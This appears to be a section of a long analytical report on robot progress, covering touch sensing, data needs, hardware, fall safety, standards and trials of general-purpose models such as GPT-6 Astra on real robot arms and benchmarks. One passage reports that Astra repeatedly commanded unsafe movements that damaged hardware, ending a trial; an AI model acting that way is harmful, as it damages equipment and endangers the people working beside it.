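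Brooks illustrates the value of touch with two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

To light a match, she also has to press it against the box with the right force. The heat from the stroke is roughly μNd, where μ is the coefficient of friction, N is the pressing force, and d is the length of the stroke. Pressing twice as hard makes twice as much heat, but pressing too hard snaps the stick. A light stroke and one twice as hard look almost the same on video.

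Gripping also depends on forces that can't be seen. Two fingers can hold up an object of weight W only if 2μN is at least W, where μ is the coefficient of friction and N is the force each finger applies. A 300-gram glass weighs about 2.9 newtons, so if μ is 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the glass is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger must press with at least 7.4 newtons. A person feels the first slip and squeezes harder. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 begins a new chunk of movements every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and a dropped glass falls 44 centimetres in 0.3 seconds.

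Most robot hands sense very little. A simple gripper may measure only how far apart its fingers are, and some also have a camera. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who says that when companies make recordings by teleoperation, the operators usually can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, can do little with its fingers except open and close them, and get no sense of touch. Holson guesses that the robots are precise to within 1 to 3 centimetres. These limits matter little for folding towels, which helps explain why robot companies so often demonstrate their robots doing laundry.

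Some laboratories are trying to record better data. One MIT group fixed a robot hand to a glove, so that the robot's fingers copy the wearer's while touch sensors record each contact. The wearer feels some resistance at the finger joints. OpenAI evidently thinks touch matters too, since it has advertised for an engineer to design touch sensors.

### How much touch does a robot need?

A manipulation researcher commenting as Oliver under the essay drew a different lesson from the match videos. He wrote that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet found a way to manage without it in about 20 seconds. His group has built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly without sensors, because the material yields to fit the object's shape. He still agreed with Brooks's overall conclusion about humanoids.

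Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that the woman works as a law clerk, and that her dexterity is very different from what a factory or nursing home needs. Without touch, nobody can pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into.

A third objection came from the history of AI. Many people used to think that a machine could not master language without some experience of the things that words refer to. Language models mastered it without that experience, which Brooks admits surprised him. Video might likewise contain enough clues about force, just as text contained enough clues about the world. For example, cloth wrinkles where somebody pulls it, and a sponge flattens under a hand. But a match and a plug hardly change shape, so video is least likely to be enough for the tasks in which force matters most.

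The results of autumn 2026 support Brooks on the value of touch. In simulated tests by Zhou and colleagues, force readings more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate. But the same experiment weakens his argument that robots first need a large store of touch data, because Astra used the readings without retraining. Real sensors wear out and are noisier than simulated ones, so a physical robot would probably gain less.

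Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. A policy maps what the robot senses now to what it should do now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. Newer systems partly address this. π0.5 writes down its next step before it moves, and Astra keeps notes from one movement to the next. But neither uses touch to adjust its grip during a step, and Brooks thinks much of human skill lies in such adjustments.

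He has revised his case only slightly. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) conceded that his third argument, that learning may be the wrong approach altogether, might not hold up, but he maintained that the other two would hold for at least ten years. In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he dismissed most home demonstrations as theatre on film sets with wide, clear walkways. He wrote this before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, but more than a year after wheeled robots with simple grippers, running π0.5, had tidied three real homes.

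The argument from touch is about matching human hands, and Brooks expects robots to fall far short of them until after 2036. He says robots' dexterity could improve "markedly" by then and still be "pathetic" by comparison. Such a robot might still be able to put dishes in a sink and clothes in a basket. So even if Brooks is entirely right about touch, a robot could pass a ten-task demonstration in 2027, unless the chosen tasks required finer dexterity, such as handling matches or shirt buttons.

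### A hundred thousand years of data

According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk of Tesla and Jensen Huang of Nvidia expect data to make humanoids capable within a few years, much as it did for chatbots. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that data will eventually produce general robots but thinks it will take much longer. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model for text and images. The largest robot dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings and had taken a team just under a year to collect. At that rate, he wrote, a general robot would be ready in 100,000 years.

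The first figure looks right. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would read about 131 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years, which is about the amount of text developers were using for large models in 2024. The second figure also looks right for its time, since a year has 8,760 hours and π0's training data came to about 10,000 hours.

The conclusion depends on several further assumptions:

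- An hour of robot data teaches a robot about as much as an hour of reading teaches a language model.
- A robot needs as many hours as a language model does.
- It starts from nothing, so what it learned from text and images doesn't reduce the total.
- Only recordings that combine video with a robot's movements count.
- Companies go on collecting at the same rate.

The last assumption is false, and Goldberg probably meant the figure as a provocation more than a forecast. If the largest dataset doubled every year from one year's worth of data in 2025, it would reach 100,000 years' worth in about 2042. Even if it grew tenfold every year, it would not get there until 2030, which is still after the end of 2027.

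Changing what counts as data makes a much bigger difference. The years below are all round-the-clock years.

| What counts as data | Years available | How many times more a robot would need |
|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | 1 | 100,000 |
| Recordings from Ambi's package-sorting machines | 22 | 4,500 |
| Dyna's first-person video of people | 114 | 880 |
| Dactyl's simulated practice with a Rubik's cube | 13,000 | 8 |
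| Everything on YouTube | 35,000 | 3 |

A general robot needs variety in its practice more than hours, so the table is a poor measure of progress. By its count, OpenAI would have closed an eighth of the gap in 2019 with Dactyl, which used one hand and one cube and repeated the same few movements for nearly all of its practice.

Goldberg leaves out video because software can't yet recover the exact three-dimensional movements of fingers from flat images. He leaves out simulation because handling objects depends on tiny bends in surfaces and changes in friction that engineers can't measure accurately, though simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips. He says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. By that standard, the 12-millimetre average error in Galbot's best reconstruction of a kitchen is far too large.

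Goldberg's assumption that robots start from nothing has held up least well. If a model can learn 99.9% of what a robot needs from text and images, the target falls from 100,000 years of data to 100, and a dataset that grew tenfold a year from 2025 would reach it in 2027. If text and images supply only half, the target is still 50,000 years and the delay hardly changes. Goldberg's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much of what a robot needs can be learned from text and images, which nobody has measured.

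Astra's results on RoboDojo suggest that a model can learn a large share of what to do without robot data, if OpenAI trained Astra on little or none, but a much smaller share of how to move precisely. Robots may not need 100,000 years of data, but they probably need a lot more data on the forces involved in touching and moving objects.

Goldberg proposes putting robots to work on narrow jobs now and collecting data as they go. Over four years, his company Ambi Robotics gathered its 22 years of recordings by sorting more than 100 million packages. The machines still drop a package a few times an hour, and a person helps. To make them reliable, Ambi combines learned models with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering", meaning methods based on geometry and physics that engineers can test one part at a time. His company sells this approach, so he has an interest in recommending it, but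 the autumn results support him. Astra did better when inverse kinematics, one of the methods Goldberg lists, calculated the joint angles.

Enough working robots could also close the gap quickly. A hundred thousand robots working 40 hours a week would record 100,000 years of data in just over four years, and a million would do it in five months. But companies won't buy a hundred thousand robots until the robots are useful. Goldberg's argument is thus mainly about timing, and it applies most strongly to the economic standard. He was still making it in January 2026 in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), which discussed why robotics had not had a moment like ChatGPT's.

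### Hands, motors and batteries

General robots need durable hands as well as better software. Engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and these are still the most common robot hands. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are tough, strong and long-lasting enough for real industrial work. A hand that closed once every five seconds for 20 hours a day would close more than five million times a year, and a human-like hand has many small joints that can fail.

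Many jobs don't need such a hand. Brooks acknowledges that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects from jumbled piles, and he expects many future humanoids to have simple grippers. Agility's new humanoid, Digit 5, takes a paddle, a pincher, a claw or a five-fingered hand, so a customer can fit the simplest one that works. Fragile hands are therefore a serious problem for a robot that must do everything a person does, but a much smaller problem for the forecast.

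Motors and frames limit how cheap robots can become. Computer chips improved exponentially because engineers kept shrinking their parts, but a robot that lifts a heavy box needs motors and limbs strong enough to lift it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's machines are perhaps four times as large as they need to be, so shrinking them might eventually cut the price to a quarter. Chips that doubled in performance every two years made a fourfold gain in four years. Mass production can lower robot prices without shrinking anything, though, so this argument applies far more to the long run than to 2027.

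Battery life is the weakest part of the case, because a robot that charges quickly can still do a day's work. In his January scorecard, Brooks complained that humanoids' batteries last minutes instead of hours and that the robots can't recharge themselves. Agility's Digit 5 runs for 90 minutes and charges in nine, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). If it did nothing but work and charge, it would work for almost 22 hours a day, which fits the company's target of more than 20, reported in *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). These are Agility's own figures for a robot that customers don't have yet, and charging this fast may wear the batteries out sooner.

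### The energy in a fall

Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He once stood too close to an older Digit when it fell over, and has not gone near a walking one since.

People store some energy in their tendons at each step and use it for the next one. Most humanoids are stiff and rely on powerful motors. Their control programs usually build on the *zero-moment point*, the point on the ground where the forces that would tip the robot over cancel out. The robot stays upright if it keeps this point under its feet, and when it stumbles, the motors swing the legs hard to bring the point back. If that fails, the robot falls with its heavy metal legs moving fast. A reader suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot starts to fall, but Brooks replied that the limbs would keep their energy, "like an axe falling on you".

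Brooks thinks small humanoids mislead people because they look safe. A robot twice as large in every direction has eight times the mass, and he concludes that it needs eight times the energy to keep its balance. That factor is too low for a fall, which releases energy equal to mgh, where m is the mass, g is the acceleration of gravity and h is the distance the centre of mass drops. Doubling the robot's size also doubles h, so the energy rises by a factor of 16.

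A 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases 65 × 9.8 × 0.8, or about 510 joules, as much as a 7-kilogram bowling ball falling from more than seven metres. A half-size version would release 32 joules. Only part of the energy from a fall would go into a person standing nearby, and padding would help, but the swinging legs add more energy.

Makers can reduce the danger by building lighter robots, and Brooks notes that many are doing so. But lighter robots carry less and can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for. Brooks sees no solid demonstration of a robot doing even one such task repeatedly.

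Wheels avoid most of this problem. A low, heavy base with four wheels stays upright when the power fails. A wheeled robot could also fulfil the forecast, at least in places without stairs. Brooks expects most robots called humanoids to have wheels before long.

### Proving that a legged robot is safe

Industrial robots have a red button that cuts the power to their motors, but cutting the power to a robot that balances can make it fall. *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* (heise online) describes Agility's solution, a *category 1 stop*, which keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to rest without falling and then switches them off. This doesn't work if the battery fails mid-step.

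Agility kept earlier versions of Digit behind barriers, as is accepted practice for industrial robots. In September 2026 it announced Digit 5, which it says can work near people without barriers, and it plans to ship the robot in 2027. Digit 5 detects people and stops or sits when one comes too close. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it dropping to its knees as somebody comes round a corner, which gives it a much shorter distance to fall.

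The robot also has to react quickly. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers Brooks's three metres in two seconds, and the robot may have less warning if the person comes around a corner. Agility has therefore brought in FORT Robotics to add protection from outside the robot. This includes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and systems that detect people beyond the range of the robot's own sensors (Koetsier, 2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*).

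In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility has said that it has already solved the problem of working safely near people. That is very hard to prove for a large fleet. If 500 robots each work 20 hours a day, and each has a dangerous fall once in 10,000 hours, the fleet has one every day. To have only one a year, each robot must go 3.65 million hours between such falls. As a rule of thumb, if there are no dangerous falls in n hours, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n per hour. The company would therefore need 11 million hours without a dangerous fall, or three years of work by the whole fleet. Agility's robots had logged about 65,000 hours by September, mostly or entirely behind barriers. Good engineering analysis can replace some of this evidence, but someone independent has to agree on what counts as good analysis.

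No safety standard yet properly covers robots that balance actively. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes them, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't apply in factories. IEEE (2025), the engineers' association, likewise found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still.

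ISO, the international standards body, is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that could become unstable without power. By June 2026 it had reached the committee-draft stage, in which national bodies comment on the text, and several stages remained. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* by Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the process. That timeline would end in mid-2028. Even then, the standard will cover only workplaces that keep the public out. A separate second part will cover fitting the robots into particular workplaces.

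Other rules are incomplete and differ between markets. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, but none of five relevant ISO texts had come out when a trade magazine reviewed them. The first international standard for legged robots appeared in September 2026, but as 李 (2026) describes it in *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布*, it measures how well they handle stairs, slopes and tasks, not whether they are safe near people. China already has a national standard for humanoids, which Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* says certifies the robot's intelligence, whereas North American rules certify the workspace. A maker may therefore have to prove different things in different markets.

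A maker can still sell a robot that no standard covers if it assesses the risks itself and persuades a customer, an insurer and a regulator. It has to repeat this at each site, which slows sales. A few factories and warehouses could plausibly have Digits working in the open during 2027. To count toward the paid-work standard, the robots would have to start by the beginning of July and do several kinds of task.

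Legged robots are much further from being ready for homes. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within about 18 months, but quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit on the challenges of a house, such as children, pets, clutter and changing light. Cass thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind driverless-car companies in collecting and learning from rare failures. His company sells services for that kind of work, but Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, similarly told Bloomberg that the path to the home "is through industry".

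## What trials on physical robots show

Trials on physical robots test the three views better than simulations do, because a simulator pauses while the model computes and simulated robots never break. If Brooks is right about touch, real robots should keep failing to handle plugs and cloth, however capable the model controlling them. If progress in general intelligence carries over to robots, those failures should become rarer with each release of GPT or Claude. And if robots need models of their own, a policy trained on robot data should outperform a general-purpose model on the same robot arm.

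### How to read a robot trial

One of the best-known videos of GPT-6 Astra shows it painting a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams found the results "astonishingly good" after several attempts. The video is decent evidence that Astra can learn from its own mistakes, but weak evidence about its reliability, because the man who posted it works for the model's maker and chose the task. Painting also tolerates half-centimetre errors that would prevent a robot from inserting a plug.

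A success rate measured over a small number of attempts can be far from the robot's true rate. If a robot succeeds 19 times out of 20, its observed success rate is 95%, but a worse robot could get the same result by luck. If the true rate is p, the chance of at least 19 successes is 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰. This comes to 2.5% when p is 0.751, so a robot with a true rate below 75% would very rarely do so well. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − p²⁰, which drops to 2.5% when p is 0.9987. The true rate is therefore probably between 75% (one failure in four attempts) and 99.9% (one in nearly 800), a range that statisticians call a 95% confidence interval.

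For 2 successes out of 20, the same calculation gives a range of 1% to 32%, so a robot that succeeds 2 times in 20 may be no worse than one that succeeds 5 times in 20.

Hundreds of runs narrow the range of a model's likely success rate. PhAIL, a public ranking of robot models, had four vision-language-action models move items from one tote to another, hundreds of times each, in a blind test with the same arm, gripper and objects. If a model succeeded in 285 of 300 such runs, or 95%, its true success rate under those conditions would probably be between 92% and 97%. That range accounts only for chance, so the rate could fall outside it in a buyer's warehouse with different lighting or slipperier packages.

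Trial results also depend on what counts as success. In one trial for *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, Astra had to drive a wheeled robot to a washing machine and press a button. The robot pressed the button in both attempts, so the team recorded two successes. Both would have been failures if success had meant starting the wash, which didn't start either time. The team blamed the machine, which needs a second press soon after the first.

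The judge may not be independent either. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared nine general-purpose models on real robot arms and used one of them, GPT-6 Astra, to grade the footage. Each attempt also kept its highest score even if the robot later undid its own work.

Video speed is easier to check, because viewers can look for anything whose natural speed they know, such as a person walking past, a pouring liquid or a falling object. A Unitree G1 humanoid controlled by Astra took 74 and a half minutes to pick up a soft toy in its faster successful attempt, so a one-minute video of the whole attempt would have to be sped up about 75 times.

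A complete log is the best protection against hidden teleoperation. In the humanoid trials, the SenseNova team archived every request to the model and every camera frame. Smaller kinds of human help are common and easy to miss. On one of the team's arms, an operator approved each movement in advance. Another robot grasped a bottle only once, after a person gave Astra advice. The team reported this help, but a viewer could not have guessed it from a clip.

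Astra controlled a pair of AgileX Piper arms in 14 reported attempts at 12 tasks, including folding a T-shirt and building a pyramid of towel rolls, and succeeded in all 14. The team describes these as demonstrations and may have left out failed attempts, so the results are good evidence of what the model can do with two arms but almost no evidence of how often it succeeds.

### GPT-6 Astra on eight robots

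The rest of the SenseNova team's trials are more informative because they include failures. The team used eight robots: three single arms with grippers, the pair of Piper arms, a pair of arms with five-fingered hands, two wheeled robots and the G1 humanoid. Astra had no demonstrations or training for any of them. For most, it got written details of the robot, such as its joint limits and camera positions, and for some it also got advice about the task. Most attempts were limited to about an hour, and an operator held an emergency stop.

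| Type of task | Successes | Observed rate | Probable true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 94% | 73–99.9% |
| Folding cloth with a Franka 3 arm | 2 of 4 | 50% | 7–93% |
| Inserting a plug, on three different arms | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Navigation and search with a wheeled robot | 9 of 23 | 39% | 20–61% |

The result for picking and placing is strong, but it depends on which attempts are counted. The 17 successes seem to come from stacking blocks (6 of 6), stacking rolls of tape (3 of 3), nesting containers (3 of 3), grasping a toy with a five-fingered hand (3 of 3) and picking up a toy with the humanoid (2 of 3). The five-fingered hand succeeded only when Astra used a grasping program written by a person. When Astra wrote its own, it failed all three times, and even with the human's program it grasped a bottle only once in three attempts. Including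 those six attempts lowers the success rate to 75% (18 of 24). On the single arms with ordinary grippers, Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

Folding is harder to score because the operators had no common standard. A second Franka arm folded a towel in both attempts and a dark-blue cloth in one of two, and the successful cloth attempt took 196 minutes. On a third arm, Astra folded clothes in all three attempts, but the operator accepted any smaller, layered packet of cloth, even with wrinkles and uneven edges. Thin cloth is also hard to pick up because the gripper has to go almost to the surface of the table. If it touches the table, the robot's safety system stops the arm, which usually ends the attempt.

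Astra failed every attempt to insert a plug. On one arm, it gripped the plug without checking whether it could insert the plug at that angle. In one attempt, it made 117 tool calls, pushed until each small move produced less motion than the last, then backed off 2.2 millimetres and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion. On another arm, two of the three attempts ended when a joint registered a collision.

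The trials don't show whether these failures came from a lack of touch, which would support Brooks, or from a lack of sight. People insert plugs largely by feel, but Astra could also hardly see what it was doing. The plug covered the socket in the wrist camera's picture, and the arm couldn't bend into the positions that would have given a better view. Astra can also improvise a crude sense of touch. On a wheeled robot that gave it no force readings, it treated changes in how hard the joints were working as a sign of contact.

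Navigation went much worse than it had in Galbot's simulated buildings. The real robot, an AgileX Tracer, had one forward-facing camera, no map and no collision detection, and it estimated its position only from the commands it had received. Astra lost track of its heading and sometimes of whether it had already reached the goal. When told to pass a chair on the left, it checked which side it was on so often that it lost its way in some attempts. It never found a vacuum machine. A better-equipped robot would probably have done better, so the 39% partly reflects the Tracer's limitations. But Astra also almost never planned a way out after a collision, which better sensors alone wouldn't fix.

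The G1 humanoid turned, walked up to a table and stopped without touching it in all three attempts, which took 8 to 13 minutes each. Astra chose only how far to turn and how long to walk, while the manufacturer's program moved the legs. This is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion in July 2026, based mostly on simulation, that general-purpose models couldn't control humanoids without a policy trained beforehand. In the separate trials with the soft toy, the team locked the robot's legs and waist. In one of the two successes, none of the 26 arm movements reached its target in time. Astra noticed that the arm was falling short and adjusted, which is useful because the robot's arms sag.

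### Why a real robot can't just keep trying

In simulation, Astra succeeded far more often when it had extra steps to correct its mistakes. It can seldom correct them on physical robots. A collision can trip a safety stop that Astra cannot reset, and the humanoid could no longer reach a toy it had knocked off the table.

Motors also get hot. During repeated grasps, the finger joints of one hand stalled under load, and the hand reached 62°C, a limit Astra had set for itself. In another trial, a wheeled robot had to collect flowers in a basket near the washing machine. It placed one of eight flowers across two attempts, both of which ended when its torso overheated. Sturdier hardware would help, and the team doesn't blame Astra for the overheating.

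Astra caused some of the damage. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the large test on RoboDojo, also tried the model on real arms. Leet and colleagues report that they stopped after 33 recorded attempts because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements and damaged the hardware. Ordinary software can block many such movements. Leet and colleagues, for instance, limited how far an arm could move in one action. But a company that wants to put robots among customers will have to show that its limits block nearly all unsafe movements.

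### The flower and the vase

The most interesting success in the eight-robot trials involved putting a plastic flower into a vase. The gripper held the stem from above, and the camera on its wrist moved with it, so Astra couldn't see the mouth of the vase below the flower. Astra had no other close view because the setup had only one Franka arm. Astra let go in the wrong place, and the flower fell beside the vase.

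When Astra used the two Piper arms, the arm holding the flower had the same blind spot. Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera pointed at the mouth of the vase, then inserted the flower. Roboticists call this *active vision*, which means moving a camera to get the information needed for the next action.

A policy trained on teleoperated recordings would be unlikely to learn to move a robot's spare arm to get a better look. Human operators usually watch the scene with their own eyes, so they have no reason to do this, and the recordings contain few examples to copy. Astra had to work out what information was missing and which part of the robot could collect it. Supporters of general-purpose models expect them to have this kind of advantage.

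It was a single success, however, and it took 21 minutes. An engineer who knew the task in advance could have pointed an extra camera at the vase for a few dollars. Active vision is much more useful in a home, where nobody can predict which cupboard door or cereal box will block the view.

### Ember-0

The best evidence on whether general-purpose models are improving on real hardware comes from Ember-0, a benchmark run by the robot infrastructure company XDOF. It has 16 tasks for a two-armed robot, with 30 attempts at each. XDOF runs six identical YAM workstations in parallel and can finish all 480 attempts in a day. People then mark each completed step, missed grasp and collision, according to 量子位.

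GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of the attempts, or about 94 of 480. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2%, or about 198. With this many attempts, luck would shift either figure by only about four percentage points, so the 21.6-point improvement is too large to be luck.

The largest gain was in picking up bread with a pair of tongs, which went from 10% to 90%, or from 3 successes to 27. That task alone accounts for 5 of the 21.6 percentage points that the average gained. Without it, the average over the other 15 tasks still rose from about 20% to 38%. The new model also improved at:

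- pulling a towel to bring a distant soft toy within reach;
- tilting a tray so that a ball rolls into a bowl;
- finding a marker pen hidden behind something;
- following an instruction on a red note;
- moving a crisp without crushing it;
- putting cereal on a tray.

GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no AI model had managed on Ember-0 before. Earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt. Cloth and rope are difficult because they change shape with every pull, so the model has to find the corners and folds again before each movement. If a corner slips, the model may lose most of its progress.

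The robots had no touch sensors, and their arms often stood still for ten or twenty seconds between movements. So a model can do at least some work with soft objects using cameras alone, even though it can't react to a slip as it happens. This is evidence against the strongest version of Brooks's argument. However, cloth on a table stays where it falls, so the model has time to look again, which it wouldn't have if a wet glass started to slide.

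GPT-6.2 Astra is still far from reliable. Its success rate averaged 41.2%, and it failed in about 282 of its 480 attempts. In XDOF's earlier results, according to 量子位, models usually understood the task and planned sensible movements, then failed while grasping, touching or carrying out a long sequence. The SenseNova trials fit the same pattern. Success rates fell most on tasks that involved complicated contact, tools or soft objects, though GPT-6.2 Astra made its most striking gains on some of these tasks.

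XDOF expects models to score near the top of Ember-0 before long, and harder tests are on the way. Robots' Last Exam opened to the public on 28 November with ten scenes from real jobs, including making bubble tea, making coffee and working a till. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on manipulation, according to the headline of 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). The scenes may not involve physical robots, so these scores may not be comparable with those on Ember-0. They do suggest that a model that can pick up bread with tongs can still be far from able to run a snack counter.

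### Different models on the same robot

Ember-0 compares one general-purpose model with its successor. Leet and colleagues compared nine such models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, again on a two-armed YAM robot. Most of the authors work at Robocurve, a company that builds tests for robots. At each setting, each model made 20 attempts at each of six tasks, with at most 40 actions per attempt. Scores included partial credit. For instance, putting one of three objects in a safe earned 25%, and putting in all three and closing the lid earned 100%.

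The best models averaged 45% to 48%, mostly from partial credit. The exception was stacking bowls, which the five stronger models did in at least 70% of attempts and the four weaker ones in at most 25%. The bowls were too wide for the gripper, so it had to pinch the thin wall. Its reading after a good pinch was the same as if it had closed on nothing, and the only way to tell the difference was to lift. The stronger models lifted every time, while the weaker ones often mistook a good grip for a miss, let go of the bowl and tried again.

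The models still had accidents despite their good judgement. They knocked objects off the table and bumped the safe shut before they had filled it. Claude Opus 5.5 squeezed the curved cap of a pen and shot it out of reach. The models did worst at standing up two bottles. In 180 attempts, they stood up one bottle six times and never both. The set-up was partly to blame, because the bottles were near the limit of the arms' reach and the software restricted how far the grippers could tilt.

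Leet and colleagues think more actions would almost certainly have raised the scores, and they describe another experiment that supports this. In that experiment, Jia and colleagues used the same type of arm but let Astra write and run its own programs. Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight versions of five tasks, which included assembly, throwing at a target and folding towels. Attempts took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the weaker models in the nine-model comparison, completed Jia and colleagues' assembly task every time. Success rates on a real arm therefore depend on the task, the time limit and the control software as well as the model.

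None of these experiments included a policy trained for robots. Macesanu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included one in a small comparison in *VICTR*. They trained Physical Intelligence's π0.5 to use demonstrations of tasks that were not in its training data. While the robot works, a second network estimates how far through the task it is. The program then finds the moment in ten recorded demonstrations when the robot was equally far along, and shows the policy what the robot did next. Choosing by progress works better than choosing the most similar picture, because a hand near a cup looks much the same before picking it up as after putting it down.

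With this help, the policy completed about 24% of 80 attempts at eight new tasks, compared with about 6% of 80 attempts for a version of π0.5 trained on the same robot but without the demonstrations. Macesanu and colleagues changed the surrounding objects between recording and testing, but did all the work in one room.

When GPT-6 Astra came out, it was tested on the same robot with the easiest and hardest of the new tasks. It put a square on a peg once in five attempts with the ten demonstrations and once in five without them. It never finished sorting items into containers. One success in ten attempts with demonstrations, counting both tasks, is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%, so the pilot can't show whether Astra is better or worse than the specially trained policy.

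The researchers' observations are more useful than the score. Astra always identified the right objects and what to do with them. When the square pushed the peg out of place, Astra detected the change and reached further. It had trouble choosing a grip that suited the object's shape and judging heights well enough to avoid collisions. Macesanu and colleagues conclude that policies trained for robots are still better at physical execution. However, they tested GPT-6 Astra, and Ember-0 suggests that Astra's successor is much better at physical execution.

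Two other comparisons favour the general-purpose models but give little detail. Robocurve reported on the website of its backer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, that Claude Fable 5 "sometimes" outperformed MolmoAct2, an openly available VLA, at simple tasks on YAM arms. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first within a day of joining RoboColosseum's trials on a small arm called the SO-101. That ranking uses Elo ratings, which are based on head-to-head contests, so the top model beats its rivals more often than they beat it, but all of them may still fail most of the time. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that general-purpose models take the top two places in a wider set of tests, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

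### Reliable and unreliable tasks

A general-purpose model with an ordinary gripper can reliably, though slowly, pick up a rigid object from a table and put it somewhere else. Models handle soft objects reliably only after the kind of practice that Physical Intelligence gave its laundry-folding policies, and GPT-6.2 Astra has only just begun to spread out a T-shirt. This difference is consistent with *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which describes policies trained on demonstrations of a single task as good at handling contact and soft materials but brittle when the task changes.

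Neither kind of model can yet reliably insert a plug into an unfamiliar socket, or search a building and bring something back. The strongest evidence from physical robots in unfamiliar homes still comes from π0.5, and Astra's results with wheeled robots are much weaker evidence.

The trials suggest that models trained for robots are better suited to work that somebody might pay for soon, because customers need a few tasks done quickly and thousands of times. General-purpose models look increasingly promising for a demonstration in which outsiders choose the tasks. Suppose the outsiders draw ten tasks at random from a large set about as hard as Ember-0 and require six successes. A robot with GPT-6 Astra's success rate would pass about 0.6% of the time, and one with GPT-6.2 Astra's about 19%. The sceptics are right about plugs and about the consequences of a mistake on real hardware, but they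 have less reason than they had in the summer to think that soft objects will delay robots for years.

A direct comparison would be more informative than any of these trials. It would test GPT-6.2 Astra and one of the newest specialised models, such as π0.7, on the same pair of robot arms, using tasks that neither developer chose and at least 30 attempts at each task.

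## What robots now do at paid work in factories, warehouses and homes

Paid work demands more of a robot than a laboratory trial does, because the robot has to repeat a long series of steps all day at a speed somebody else sets. A robot that succeeds nine times out of ten does well in most laboratory trials, but on one of BMW's car assembly lines it would fail about four times an hour. The companies that have put humanoids to work have so far mostly given them one simple job, often in a building already full of machines.

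### What reliability means over a shift

Suppose a task has 100 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If a single error ruins the task, the chance of finishing it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. To finish 99% of the time, the robot would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time. A robot that notices and fixes its mistakes doesn't need to be that accurate. If it still gets 99% of steps right but fixes nine errors in ten, only one step in 1,000 is left wrong, and the chance of finishing rises to 90%.

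Even a low failure rate leads to several failures a shift when a robot repeats a task hundreds of times. Humanoids made by Figure worked on a BMW line in 2025, where loading parts took 37 seconds, according to 数智前线. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* explains that the full cycle, including loading, could take 84 seconds. At that pace, a robot would complete 342 cycles in an eight-hour shift, or 428 in the ten-hour shift that the robots actually worked. With a 99% success rate, it would fail about three times in eight hours and four times in ten.

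| Success rate per 84-second cycle | Failures in a ten-hour shift | Average time between failures | Shifts with no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 43 | 14 minutes | almost none |
| 99% | 4.3 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 1.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.43 | 23 hours | 65% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | 233 hours | 96% |

Figure's targets at BMW were for its robot to load all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no interventions during a shift. The second target is much harder. A robot that only just met the first would complete a shift without a loading error about once in 74 shifts. To meet the second on most days, it would have to fail roughly a tenth as often, or fix nearly all its own mistakes.

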